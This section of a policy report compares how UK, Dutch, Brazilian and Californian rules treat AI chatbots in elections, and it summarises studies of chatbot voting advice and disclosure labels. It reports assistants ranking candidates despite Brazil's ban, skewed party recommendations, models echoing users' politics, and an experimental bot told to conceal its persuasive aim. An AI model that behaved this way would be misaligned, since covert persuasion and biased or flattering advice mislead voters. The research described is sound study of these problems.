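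- Parties, candidates, elected politicians and registered campaign groups must also include one on unpaid material that aims to win or lose votes at a particular election.

The United Kingdom's rule for unpaid material, which has no Canadian equivalent, makes it unnecessary to decide whether a party's website chatbot is an advertisement. Section 42 also addresses a version of Lin's question about computing costs. Under that section, payments for setting up, operating or maintaining one's own website or app are not payments for an advertisement. The party's bill from an AI company is therefore almost certainly an operating cost. The party still needs an imprint because it is a registered party seeking votes.

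An unregistered outside group needs an imprint only on paid advertisements. If the people behind Dean.Bot had built a British version on their own website without registering, they could have left their names off it. The Local Government Association advises councillors that imprints have no regulated period, so paid advertisements need them year-round.

Paid answers in a general assistant are harder to classify. Under the Electoral Commission's *Draft statutory guidance on digital imprints* (2023), material is a paid advertisement only if someone pays the platform to publish it as one. A paid influencer's post doesn't qualify, because the money goes to the influencer, not the platform. An AI company that accepts money to praise a party's housing plan resembles both the influencer and the platform, since it writes the praise and owns the platform. If a party pays, the answer probably needs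 an imprint either way, since it was published on the party's behalf. If an unregistered company pays, the answer needs one only if it counts as a paid advertisement.

### Chat replies, texts and calls

The Act covers text, images, speech and music in electronic form, but it excludes phone calls and SMS messages. British rules on an AI's messages therefore depend on the app that delivers them. A party could send 40,000 voters an opening message by SMS without an imprint, but it would need one to send the same message by WhatsApp, because the Commission's guidance lists WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram and MMS picture messages as covered. Many phones now send ordinary-looking texts over the internet through a newer standard called RCS. These probably need an imprint because they are not SMS messages, but a campaign might not know which kind each voter received.

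The United Kingdom's digital imprint rules don't cover an AI that phones voters, but they do cover a voice bot that people talk to on a party's website. The imprint must be audible if the bot only speaks, and in writing if the page also shows text.

The Act applies only to published material, meaning material made available to the public or a section of it. The party's opening WhatsApp message to 40,000 voters meets that definition, but a reply to one voter might not. The Commission's guidance treats messages in a private group of friends, and emails that a party sends only to its members, as unpublished. A party could argue that a reply to one person is more private than either, but the voter is a stranger to the party, and anyone who wrote to the bot would get an answer. On a website, the better view is that the party has published the chatbot itself, and each reply is part of it. The guidance's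 examples date from May 2023 and don't include a chatbot, but its principles apply to new platforms. Ministers can change the definitions by regulation.

If each reply did need an imprint, the imprint would usually have to be in the reply itself. A link to it is acceptable only if including the full text isn't reasonably practicable, which depends on what the platform allows, not on what the campaign prefers. WhatsApp has ample room for the full text, although the Commission's sample imprint for a candidate and agent, at about 90 characters, would be longer than many chat replies. The imprint must also stay with the message if someone forwards it unaltered. A fixed line above the chat would meet this requirement on a website that people share by link, but not in a WhatsApp thread from which a voter forwards one message.

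Campaigners often fail to meet the requirements even for ordinary posts. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026) cites research on the 2024 general election that found some form of imprint on 68.9 percent of the material that needed one. Only 5.7 percent met every requirement. Readers had to click through to find half of the imprints, and 37.7 percent were illegible, mostly because the text was tiny. The police enforce the rules for material about a particular candidate, and the Electoral Commission enforces them for material about parties. Neither would ordinarily see a private chat unless a voter reported it.

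### Counting the cost in Britain

The Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 limits campaign spending by British parties. A party that contests every seat in Great Britain may spend about £34 million. Campaign spending includes advertising of any kind in any medium, a description that fits a chatbot on a party's website. It also includes unsolicited material addressed to voters, which fits a bot that texts people, even though SMS messages need no imprint.

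The limit applies to the 365 days before a general election. If the party in the Canadian example were British and the election were in October, the costs of all 23 weeks of hosting and conversations would count, along with the developer's fee. The $33,000 that falls outside the Canadian election limit would count toward the British one. The salaries of a party's own staff don't count, however, so a British party could keep the $90,000 out of its total by having its own engineers build the chatbot.

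Outside groups must register with the Electoral Commission if they plan to spend more than £10,000 across the United Kingdom on regulated campaigning. A chatbot that tries to win votes for a party would normally count as regulated campaigning, because the Commission applies a purpose test very similar to its test for unpaid election material. Registered groups must also put imprints on their unpaid material. A small group with a cheap chatbot can stay below the threshold and avoid both duties, whereas a Canadian group would have to register at $500.

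### The Representation of the People Bill

The British government is changing these rules through the Representation of the People Bill, which passed the House of Commons on 2 September 2026 and went to the House of Lords the next day, according to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). The government's plans would require unregistered groups to put imprints on unpaid campaign material and would raise the Electoral Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000, as Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill* explains. The first change would close the gap that a British Dean.Bot could use, but neither would extend the imprint rules to SMS messages or phone calls.

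*Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill*, proposed by Lord Doyle, would extend the UK's ban on political advertising on television and radio to providers of online audio and video, including services on smart speakers. This might stop a party from buying a spoken recommendation in a voice assistant, but it wouldn't affect typed answers. At the start of December, the bill was still before the Lords, who had not yet considered the amendment.

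UK ministers have also rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians. In a Lords debate on 30 November, they argued that there is no reliable way to tell what is real online (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). Canada had enacted its own ban five months earlier.

### The same chatbot in each country

The table applies both countries' current rules during an election campaign.

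| Chatbot | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A party's chatbot on its own website | No tagline | Imprint |
| A party's bot that sends SMS messages | No tagline | No imprint |
| The same bot on WhatsApp | No tagline | Imprint on the opening message, and perhaps on replies |
| A party's chatbot that a news site hosts for a fee | Tagline, and a registry entry if the site is large enough | Imprint, but no public registry |
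| An outside group's $2,000 website chatbot that supports a candidate | No tagline, but the group must register | No imprint, and no need to register |
| A paid chatbot that argues an issue without naming a party | Tagline if voters clearly associate the issue with a party | Usually no imprint |

Canada could adopt the British rule for unpaid party material without changing the placement-cost test, and ordinary supporters could still post what they liked. Britain could adopt Canada's $500 threshold, but many small groups would then have to file reports over a few leaflets. Neither change would put a sponsor's name on an SMS conversation, the form American campaigns used most in 2026.

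## Asking a chatbot how to vote: the Netherlands and Brazil

A voter who asks ChatGPT whom to vote for starts the conversation herself, and usually nobody has paid for the answer. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* (Erikson, 2026) reports that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to seek such advice before the parliamentary election of October 2025. Nearly 5 percent of British voters had done so before the local elections of May 2026. The Dutch data protection authority responded with a warning, while Brazil's electoral court banned AI companies from giving such advice.

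### The Dutch test

Dutch voters have long used online voting aids such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which present a fixed set of policy statements and compare the user's answers with the parties' positions. *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a comparison of four well-known chatbots with these aids. In more than 56 percent of cases, the chatbots ranked either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80 percent.

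Chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ranked the PVV first in about 30 percent of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in about 25 percent, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). They tended to direct anyone with right-wing views to the PVV and anyone with left-wing views to GroenLinks-PvdA. They rarely suggested the centrist D66 or the conservative-liberal VVD, and hardly ever the Christian Democrats (CDA), even when a voter's positions matched the party's perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

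The right figure to compare with 56 percent depends on the mix of voters in the test. If each of the 15 parties had been the best match equally often, these two would have come first in about 13 percent of cases. If the test had mirrored the electorate, they would have come first in about 30 percent, their combined share of the actual vote. The chatbots put them first far more often than either figure. They barely mentioned D66, which narrowly won the election.

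Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, urged people not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on providers to prevent their use as voting guides, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). The authority did not order either group to act. Its main powers come from data protection law, which restricts what a company may do with a user's political opinions but doesn't require it to match the user with the right party. The AI Act's high-risk entry for systems intended to influence votes did not yet apply, and it may not cover a general assistant anyway.

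The chatbots were still recommending parties when the authority ran a follow-up test for the municipal elections of March 2026, and they suggested local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson attributes this to the lack of information about local parties, which get less press coverage and publish less detailed programmes. Chatbots may therefore give their worst advice in local elections, which voters tend to know least about.

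### Brazil's rules of 2024 and 2026

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) judges election disputes and writes detailed rules for each election. For the 2024 municipal elections, it required campaigns to label AI-generated images, audio and video clearly and to state which technology they had used. It banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate. It allowed campaigns to talk to voters through labelled chatbots that did not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. Dean.Bot would have broken the rule against simulated conversations even if Dean Phillips had consented and the site had carried a notice.

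These rules dealt with material that campaigns produce. Six researchers from Brazilian civil society groups point out in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) that the rules did not cover voters who use general assistants as a source of information. They cite a 2025 survey in which 9.7 percent of Brazilians had used chatbots in this way.

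The court filled the gap on 2 March 2026, when it unanimously approved the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) for the general election in October. Article 28 now forbids companies that offer AI systems to do either of the following, "even if requested by the user":

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances;
- give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or otherwise favour or disfavour anyone in the election, directly or indirectly.

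The judge who drafted the resolution, Kassio Nunes Marques, said the aim was to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' decisions. The resolution also bans new AI-generated content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if the content is labeled.

The ban on voting advice applies to the company that offers the assistant. A user who asks for a recommendation breaks no rule, and neither does the recommended candidate. The law is less clear when a party rents a model and builds its own chatbot. The 2024 rule lets the party run a labelled chatbot, which will naturally recommend its candidate, but the 2026 rule could be read to forbid the AI company from supplying those recommendations. The sensible reading limits the ban to assistants offered to the public for general use, but the text does not state that limit.

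The resolution sets no fine for breaking the ban, although it expressly allows daily fines for breaches of a different article. The electoral lawyer Diogo Rais told the news agency AFP that a court could still order a company to comply and fine it daily until it did (*Chatbots at the ballot box*, The Star, 2026). The amount is not fixed in advance, and the company could challenge it.

Two other provisions might put pressure on AI companies. Platforms share liability if they fail to remove AI-generated content that breaks the rules, but that duty fits a video on a social network better than a private answer seen by one person. Companies must also write a compliance plan that covers article 28, with measurable indicators and deadlines. Companies that sell paid promotion of political posts need such a plan to keep their accreditation, which gives the court some leverage over a company like Meta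 but little over one that sells no political advertising.

### Whether the assistants complied

Weeks after the ban took effect, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates were, and all three ranked them. ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas, who had ruled out running, and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options. President Lula placed between second and fifth, and his main rival, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, came last or did not appear. OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google said Gemini's answers follow users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views.

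The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) ran the most systematic tests. It put the same questions to seven assistants in March 2026, before the ban, and again in May, using a new free account on each service and a new conversation for each question. The questions included "Who should I vote for as president?" and, for five states, "Who is the best candidate for governor?" ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) reports that the share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66 percent in March to 78 percent in May. *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* (Alves, 2026) reports that the share was 90 percent in a later round, from 2 to 6 July, which covered the presidency and all 27 governorships.

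| Assistant | March, before the ban | May | July, president | July, governors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 67% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 100% | 81% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 67% | 85% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 50% | 81% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 81% | 93% |

The safest conclusion from these figures is that the ban had little visible effect in its first four months, not that it backfired. Meta AI accounts for the whole increase between March and May. It refused election questions in March, and Meta replaced its underlying model in April. Without Meta AI, the average fell from 77 to 74 percent. The samples are also small. The May percentages fit 11 questions per assistant, so ChatGPT's rise from 82 to 91 percent was a single answer, and the July figures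 for the presidency fit six questions. The July average is higher partly because most of the questions concerned governors, whom the assistants ranked more often.

ITS Rio also defined ranking broadly. It counted lists from best to worst, answers that singled out one candidate, and answers that named only a few without explaining why. Claude often declined to pick the best candidate and then presented the names in order. Asked about the governorship of Ceará, Grok recommended nobody but opened by calling Ciro Gomes the "strongest" in the polls. ITS Rio acknowledged in May that the courts had not settled how to interpret the ban, and chose to treat any ranking as a violation, whatever the criterion.

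That choice helps explain why the court's own staff reached a different verdict. On 2 September, its disinformation unit told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The article treats this assessment as generous and cites a new study of eight chatbots. Just before the first round on 4 October, a survey by the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research institute, found that assistants avoided recommending a vote. But when they named both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, they put Lula first 98.7 percent of the time (Caparroz, 2026, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*). The foundation did not interpret this as a sign of political preference, and an incumbent president is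 an obvious person to name first.

The resolution forbids companies to "prioritise" candidates. If naming one candidate before another counts as prioritising, almost any useful answer breaks the rule, because every list has to put someone first. If only evaluating candidates counts, Grok's remark about the polls may be lawful, since a newspaper could print the same sentence.

Tests by the campaign group Ekō found clearer violations. Between 24 June and 1 July, it put 25 questions to four assistants, posing as a conservative, a progressive and a neutral voter. Grok suggested Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative and told him that voting for Lula made no sense given his profile. It suggested Lula to the progressive (Diário da Região, 2026, editorial, *Alucinação eleitoral*). Ekō also checked the answers against electoral law, court decisions and news reports, and judged 24 percent of Meta AI's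 answers wrong or partly wrong, compared with 12 percent for ChatGPT and Grok and 8 percent for Gemini (Lopes, 2026, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*). Meta AI denied that former president Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted and imprisoned.

The court did enforce its rules on synthetic media. In an August ruling (TSE, 2026), for example, it applied the labelling duty to AI-generated images. Voters can report a fake image and a judge can order its removal, but a recommendation in a private chat can't be removed this way. A judge would have to order the company to change how its assistant answers everyone. Federal prosecutors had the evidence for such a case, because they were partners in the ITS Rio study and had its May report.

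### Why advertising and campaign finance law miss these answers

Brazil's rule depends on what the assistant tells the user, while the other countries' laws depend on who paid, who is speaking or what the speaker intended. A general assistant asked how to vote might name a party because of patterns in its training data, even though nobody paid for the answer and nobody at the company wanted that party to win.

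| Jurisdiction | What would bring the answer within the law | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The company spends money for the purpose of influencing an election | No |
| European Union (TTPA) | The message comes from a political actor or is designed to influence a vote | No |
| Canada | Someone pays for placement, or an outside group promotes a party or candidate | Probably not |
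| United Kingdom | Someone pays for an advertisement, or a party, candidate or registered group publishes the message | No |
| Brazil | The company's assistant ranks, recommends or favours a candidate or party | Yes |

In the United States, the FEC's commercial-purpose rule protects a company's spending on a chatbot that answers every kind of question, because the company is spending money to run a product. This is true even if the chatbot tells a user to "vote for Smith," the plainest form of express advocacy.

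Telling the company about the bias would probably not change that, because a measured bias in Gmail's spam filter did not change the FEC's view of Google. An AI company that read the Dutch authority's findings and did nothing would have been careless, but it would not have designed its answers to help the PVV.

Because Brazil's rule doesn't depend on intent, it also applies when a company steers its chatbot's answers, which American law mostly doesn't cover. If a company secretly told its assistant to praise one presidential candidate, Brazilian prosecutors could prove a violation from the answers alone.

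If someone paid for a chatbot's answer, ordinary advertising law would apply to it again. Erikson worries that companies that sell advertising will steer users towards conversations where they can show ads, or work sponsored political content into their chatbots' advice. OpenAI's current policy prohibits political ads. Brazil's ban covers any recommendation, so even one labelled as paid would be unlawful there.

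### A ban or a duty to be accurate

Supporters of the ban worry about the authority users give a chatbot's answer. Carla Rodrigues of Data Privacy Brasil, who coordinates a project that tested five chatbots in April, calls the problem "false neutrality" in Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* (2026). Users may mistake a ranking for objective analysis when its criteria are vague or hidden. Politicians sometimes encourage this, as when Flávio Bolsonaro told his followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is". Boselli and colleagues add that each person receives the answer privately, so journalists and rival parties can't spot an error as they could in a newspaper. A ban also spares regulators from deciding which recommendation would have been correct.

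Erikson argues that a blanket ban would deprive voters of useful help. Party programmes take some knowledge to use, and conventional voting aids mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. A chatbot can explain a pension policy at whatever level the user needs, at any hour and without judging them. Erikson would instead require companies to adopt policies that limit errors and bias in voting advice, and would have independent auditors check the results.

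Chatbots can still give voters some help under the ban. The TSE's AI assistant, ChatVote, tells people where to vote and gives them the electoral calendar (Senado Notícias, 2026, *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores*). When asked about the best candidate for governor of Pernambuco, DeepSeek named nobody and suggested comparing proposals, records and alliances. That answer complies with the ban but leaves the comparison to the voter. The easiest way to comply is to refuse to answer, as Meta AI did in March. It had the best score in the study that month but was the least useful to anyone with a question about the election. Since most assistants kept ranking candidates, Brazil's election can't show how much voters would lose under a ban that worked.

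A duty to be accurate only works for questions that have a standard of correctness. If a user gives her views on rent, immigration and nuclear power and asks which party is closest, an auditor can check the answer against the parties' published positions, much as the Dutch authority did. No such standard exists if she asks who would make the best president. The law could require an assistant to treat candidates evenly, but people would disagree about whether that means equal praise, equal space or listing the names in the same order for every user.

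Grok's advice to Ekō's two partisan voters shows how far apart the two approaches are. It flagrantly breached the Brazilian ban, yet a voting aid would very likely have suggested the same candidates. The Dutch chatbots were less accurate, because they sent people to parties that did not match their views. Advice that follows the user's politics as closely as Grok's did still carries a risk. Researchers at the State University of Campinas found that all 21 language models they tested shifted towards the user's political leaning (La Banca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon'*). A model that guesses a conservative's party from her first sentence may never tell her that she agrees with the left on housing, as a fixed questionnaire can.

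The better rule would treat the two kinds of question differently. A ban makes sense for "who is the best candidate?", because the assistant has no sound basis for an answer and the user may think it does. For questions about which party matches a user's views, a duty to be accurate would preserve the help that Erikson describes, provided the assistant explained which positions led to the match and considered every party on the ballot. In the May test, most assistants left out Brazil's minor presidential candidates, so a voter who would have preferred one of them might not have learned that candidate was running.

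Both a ban and an accuracy duty require regular testing. Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argues that Brazil already has the ban but lacks public tests of whether chatbots obey it. An accuracy duty would need more tests, including in local races, where the Dutch follow-up found the weakest coverage. But a ban is easier to test only if the court specifies what it forbids. In Brazil, researchers counted a list of candidates in polling order as a violation, while the court's staff praised the same assistants for their restraint.

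## Disclosure: what telling the voter achieves

Most lawmakers outside Brazil let chatbots talk about candidates but require disclosures to voters. A voter who gets a text from a bot working for a candidate could learn from a disclaimer who paid for it, from an identity disclosure that she is writing to an AI, and from an intent disclosure that the AI has instructions to win her vote for that candidate.

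Election law has required disclaimers for decades, and newer laws in California and the European Union add rules on disclosing that the speaker is a bot. The EU's label for paid political advertisements comes closest to disclosing intent, because it marks a message as political advertising, but it doesn't include the sponsor's instructions to the bot.

### Rules that make a bot identify itself

California passed its bot law, SB 1001, in 2018, when the main worry was fake accounts on social media. Its core rule, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids people to use a bot online to influence a vote or make a sale while hiding that it is a bot. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it.

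California's section 17941 applies only if the person using a bot intends to mislead people about its artificial nature in order to deceive them about the content of its messages. A campaign that lets voters take its bot for a volunteer, but has it describe a candidate's policies accurately, has probably not broken the law. The law also applies only "online", which it defines as appearing on a public-facing website or application, so an SMS conversation may not qualify. It does not require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, although NPR has reported that California campaigns must do so.

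Enforcement looks limited. The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). Schwartz (2019) concluded that private citizens probably can't sue, and noted that the state expected the law to take up less than one attorney's time a year. No case under the disclosure law appears to have become public since it took effect in July 2019. The first draft would also have required online platforms to take users' reports of undisclosed bots, act on them and report regularly to the Attorney General, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), but legislators dropped those duties.

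California came close to adopting a stronger rule in 2025. AB 410 would have required any bot that people could mistake for a human to disclose in its first message that it was a bot, and to answer truthfully when asked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) lists a penalty of $1,000 per violation, support from Microsoft and a vote of 77 to 2 in the Assembly. But a committee held the bill back that August, so the 2018 wording still stands.

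The European rule has fewer conditions. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI, unless that is already obvious. It applies regardless of payment, political content or intent to deceive. It therefore covers a party's own website chatbot, which needs no label under the TTPA if the party built and runs it. But the rule doesn't require the chatbot to mention the party or what the party wants from the voter.

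### Laws on AI-made advertisements

American states have done much more about AI in political advertisements. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* lists 29 laws in 23 states, not all of them about elections. The election laws typically require a label on realistic fakes that show a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did, and many apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before a vote. Minnesota bans such fakes, even labelled ones, if the maker intends to injure a candidate or influence an election.

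These laws don't cover a bot that types arguments for Smith, because it doesn't depict anyone. California's AB 2355 is broader, because it doesn't depend on a false depiction of a candidate. It requires political committees to attach the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" to certain advertisements. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the duty as covering images, video and audio. If Smith's committee posts an AI-made picture of her outside a hospital, the picture may need the label, but a 20-minute typed conversation in which its bot persuades a voter that she will save the hospital does not.

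An AI caller like Ashley fits the disclosure rules more easily because it produces audio. An older California rule, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) summarises, may also apply. A caller who uses an automatic device to play messages must begin with a live human voice that gives the organisation's name and asks whether the person consents to hear the recording. It is debatable whether a bot that composes its replies plays "prerecorded" messages.

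Even the labeling rules that do apply are hard to enforce. California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces AB 2355, warned in June 2025 that it might be unable to hold violators accountable without a reliable tool for detecting AI in audio, video and photos. The AI Ads Act, which Senator Adam Schiff reintroduced in Congress on 30 July 2026, is also aimed at false depictions. It would prohibit using AI to misrepresent candidates or committees, according to *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine*, an opinion newsletter from WSJ Free Expression. It would not affect a bot that speaks honestly for its own candidate.

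### Testing an AI label against a statement of intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested identity and intent disclosure side by side in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They recruited 1,500 British adults and gave each of them one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated the proposal, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again on a 100-point scale.

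The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for the proposal. Its instructions, which had proved the most persuasive in the study of 76,977 responses by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, told it to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Every participant read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The server running the bot did not receive participants' group assignments, so the bot couldn't adjust its arguments to the label.

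| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No label (509 people) | A plain chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label (494 people) | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, on screen for at least 10 seconds, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent disclosure (497 people) | The same card with the bot's goal and instructions added, and a banner stating that the bot was "instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 points |

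The AI label made no practical difference. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and their test ruled out a larger one. The label also didn't make people feel less warmly towards the bot or make them more likely to feel manipulated.

Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8 percent of the labelled group remembered it afterwards. But they already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99 percent said so, probably because the chatbot wrote fluent paragraphs packed with evidence. Almost 30 percent of the unlabelled group remembered seeing a label, though there was none.

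Adding the intent disclosure cut the effect by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone, give or take about 2.4 points. The disclosure's estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies and didn't depend on whether people had liked the policy beforehand. Participants who read the bot's instructions argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They sent 3.4 messages on average, compared with 3.0 in the unlabelled group, so shorter conversations don't explain the weaker effect.

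Half the persuasive effect remained after disclosure, which fits the *Nature* experiments by Lin and colleagues, where chatbots influenced voters who knew that persuasion was the aim. Disclosing the intent to persuade makes people more critical of the arguments, but they still consider them.

Several features of the experiment limit what a legislator can take from it:

- The card disclosed the bot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, all at once. The last item is damaging, and an honest campaign's bot would have no such instruction to disclose. A plain "this bot wants you to vote for Smith" might reduce persuasion by less.
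- The researchers tested one model with one set of instructions, and chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. None of the conversations was about a candidate.
- People who see the same warning in every chat may stop noticing it.
- Participants had to complete two rounds before they could move on. Of the 1,025 who reached a card, 15 left before the chat began. A voter who reads the same card on her phone can simply delete the text.

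The last point means that real disclosures could have a stronger or weaker effect than the experiment suggests. The campaign loses more than half its effect if a warning puts off the people the bot would have persuaded, and less than half if it puts off mainly those who would have resisted.

The result also does not show that identity disclosure is useless everywhere. A text bot that writes two short sentences at a time, after a human has sent the first message, is harder to recognise than the one in the experiment. But telling voters that they are talking to an AI may still not change how far they are persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier study by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. If so, the case for identity disclosure has to rest on something else, such as a voter's wish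 not to spend time arguing with a machine.

### Do campaigns have a reason to hide?

On these figures, disclosing a bot's intent cuts its effect by about half and also damages the campaign's standing. People who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable, and wanted stiffer penalties for the campaign, than people who saw only the AI label. Each difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

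*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, an earlier study by the same two researchers (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), measured how people judge such outreach before any conversation takes place. It surveyed 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons in February and March. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk. The descriptions varied in whether the campaigner was a human or an AI chatbot and whether the purpose was to inform or persuade.

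People thought worse of an organisation if it used an AI chatbot or openly tried to persuade them. On a seven-point scale, using AI lowered its rating by 0.55 points in the United States and 0.48 in Britain, while openly trying to persuade lowered it by 0.38 and 0.40. People also found AI outreach less acceptable and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. But they were no less willing to take part in the conversation when the campaigner was an AI. Openly trying to persuade made Britons slightly less willing, and the similar drop among Americans was small enough to be due to chance.

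In both countries, the penalty for combining AI and persuasion was no worse than the sum of the two separate penalties, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In Britain, the penalty for using AI was smaller on several measures when the outreach was openly persuasive. A British campaign that already admits it is trying to persuade voters therefore loses less on those measures by disclosing its use of AI than one that doesn't.

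Participants were reacting to a paragraph, not a real message, and answers about hypothetical outreach may overstate how much people mind. Still, the two studies suggest that campaigns have less reason to hide the AI than to hide the intent to persuade. Hiding the AI gains a campaign little when most people recognise it anyway, and in the July experiment the AI label alone brought no extra penalty. Convos, as noted earlier, even encourages its clients to disclose. Hiding the intent helps a campaign much more, so few campaigns are likely to disclose it while their rivals stay silent. If the law required disclosure, campaigns that obeyed would no longer be at a disadvantage to each other, but the law would not stop an anonymous group that runs a downloaded model and ignores the rule.

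Neither study measured what happens when voters learn of a concealment later, from a newspaper or a forwarded screenshot. The risk of exposure may deter some campaigns from concealment, particularly those with a reputation to protect after election day.

### What the proposals would add

In a brief for the Mila institute, Lin asks Canada to require a year-round notice on every partisan chatbot, identifying it as an AI and naming its sponsor. The notice would stay visible for the whole conversation. The proposal builds on a 2024 recommendation by Canada's Chief Electoral Officer, not yet law, that AI-generated election messages carry a clear marker during regulated periods, whether or not anyone paid to distribute them.

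Canada would gain most from requiring the sponsor's name, because a party's own chatbot there currently needs no tagline. No one has tested whether the name would also make voters more guarded. In the July experiment, all three groups knew that some campaign was behind the bot, and two of them still moved by about 13 points. But "a campaign promoting this policy" is vague, and a voter might discount an argument about hospitals much more heavily if she sees that it comes from a party she dislikes or a private hospital chain. The name of a party she trusts could have the opposite effect. Either way, she would know whom to hold responsible for a false claim.

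An intent disclosure would need only one more sentence, such as "This AI works for Smith's campaign and is instructed to persuade you to vote for Smith." At about 85 characters, it fits easily in an opening text. The disclosure in the July experiment quoted the bot's instructions at some length, and nobody has tested whether a single sentence works as well.

Disclosure may add little for a bot with Smith's name at the top, because most voters will guess that it is campaigning for Smith. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to earlier research on sponsored posts, in which disclosure changed people's responses when it told them something new and had little effect when the purpose was obvious. By that reasoning, the duty would have the most effect where the purpose is hidden, as when a company has instructed its general assistant to mention Smith favourably. An assistant with no such instruction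 would have nothing to disclose, even if it named a party when a user asked how to vote.

A disclosure duty that applies when a chatbot is instructed to persuade would also avoid a problem that worries Adam Silver, who chairs the FPPC. In Campaigns & Elections' *California’s Top Politics Watchdog on AI and Influencers* (2026), Silver argued that if every advertisement made with any help from AI had to carry a label, people would see the label everywhere and ignore it. Under such a rule, a campaign that used AI to correct a leaflet's grammar would have to give the same warning as one whose bot argued with 6,000 people.

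An intent disclosure depends on the sponsor's honesty. A campaign could describe a bot built to win votes as one that "answers questions about the candidate". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

American regulators could require less than this and still improve on the current rules. Once it regains a quorum, the FEC could add text conversations to the messages that need a disclaimer. States can write rules for their own elections, as North Dakota has for virtual assistants, but Silver acknowledged that California can't regulate federal campaigns. Silver hopes instead that states with working rules will agree on model language for others to copy. Consultants already complain that differences between state rules make it hard to use AI even for harmless things like stock photos.

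### The free-speech objection

In the United States, any such disclosure rule must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. The most relevant rulings concern California's other 2024 laws on AI in elections.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr. Reagan", published a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement in which her altered voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and the post drew more than 100 million views. California responded with AB 2839, which let anyone who received a deceptive AI-made election video sue the person who distributed it. Satire was exempt only if it was labeled throughout, in type as large as the largest text in the video. Kohls said the label would fill the frame.

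The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) blocked the law two weeks after the governor signed it. Judge John Mendez found that the label forced satirists to say something they would not have chosen to say, and that its size made it too burdensome even under the looser tests courts apply to some disclosures. He added that labelling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster".

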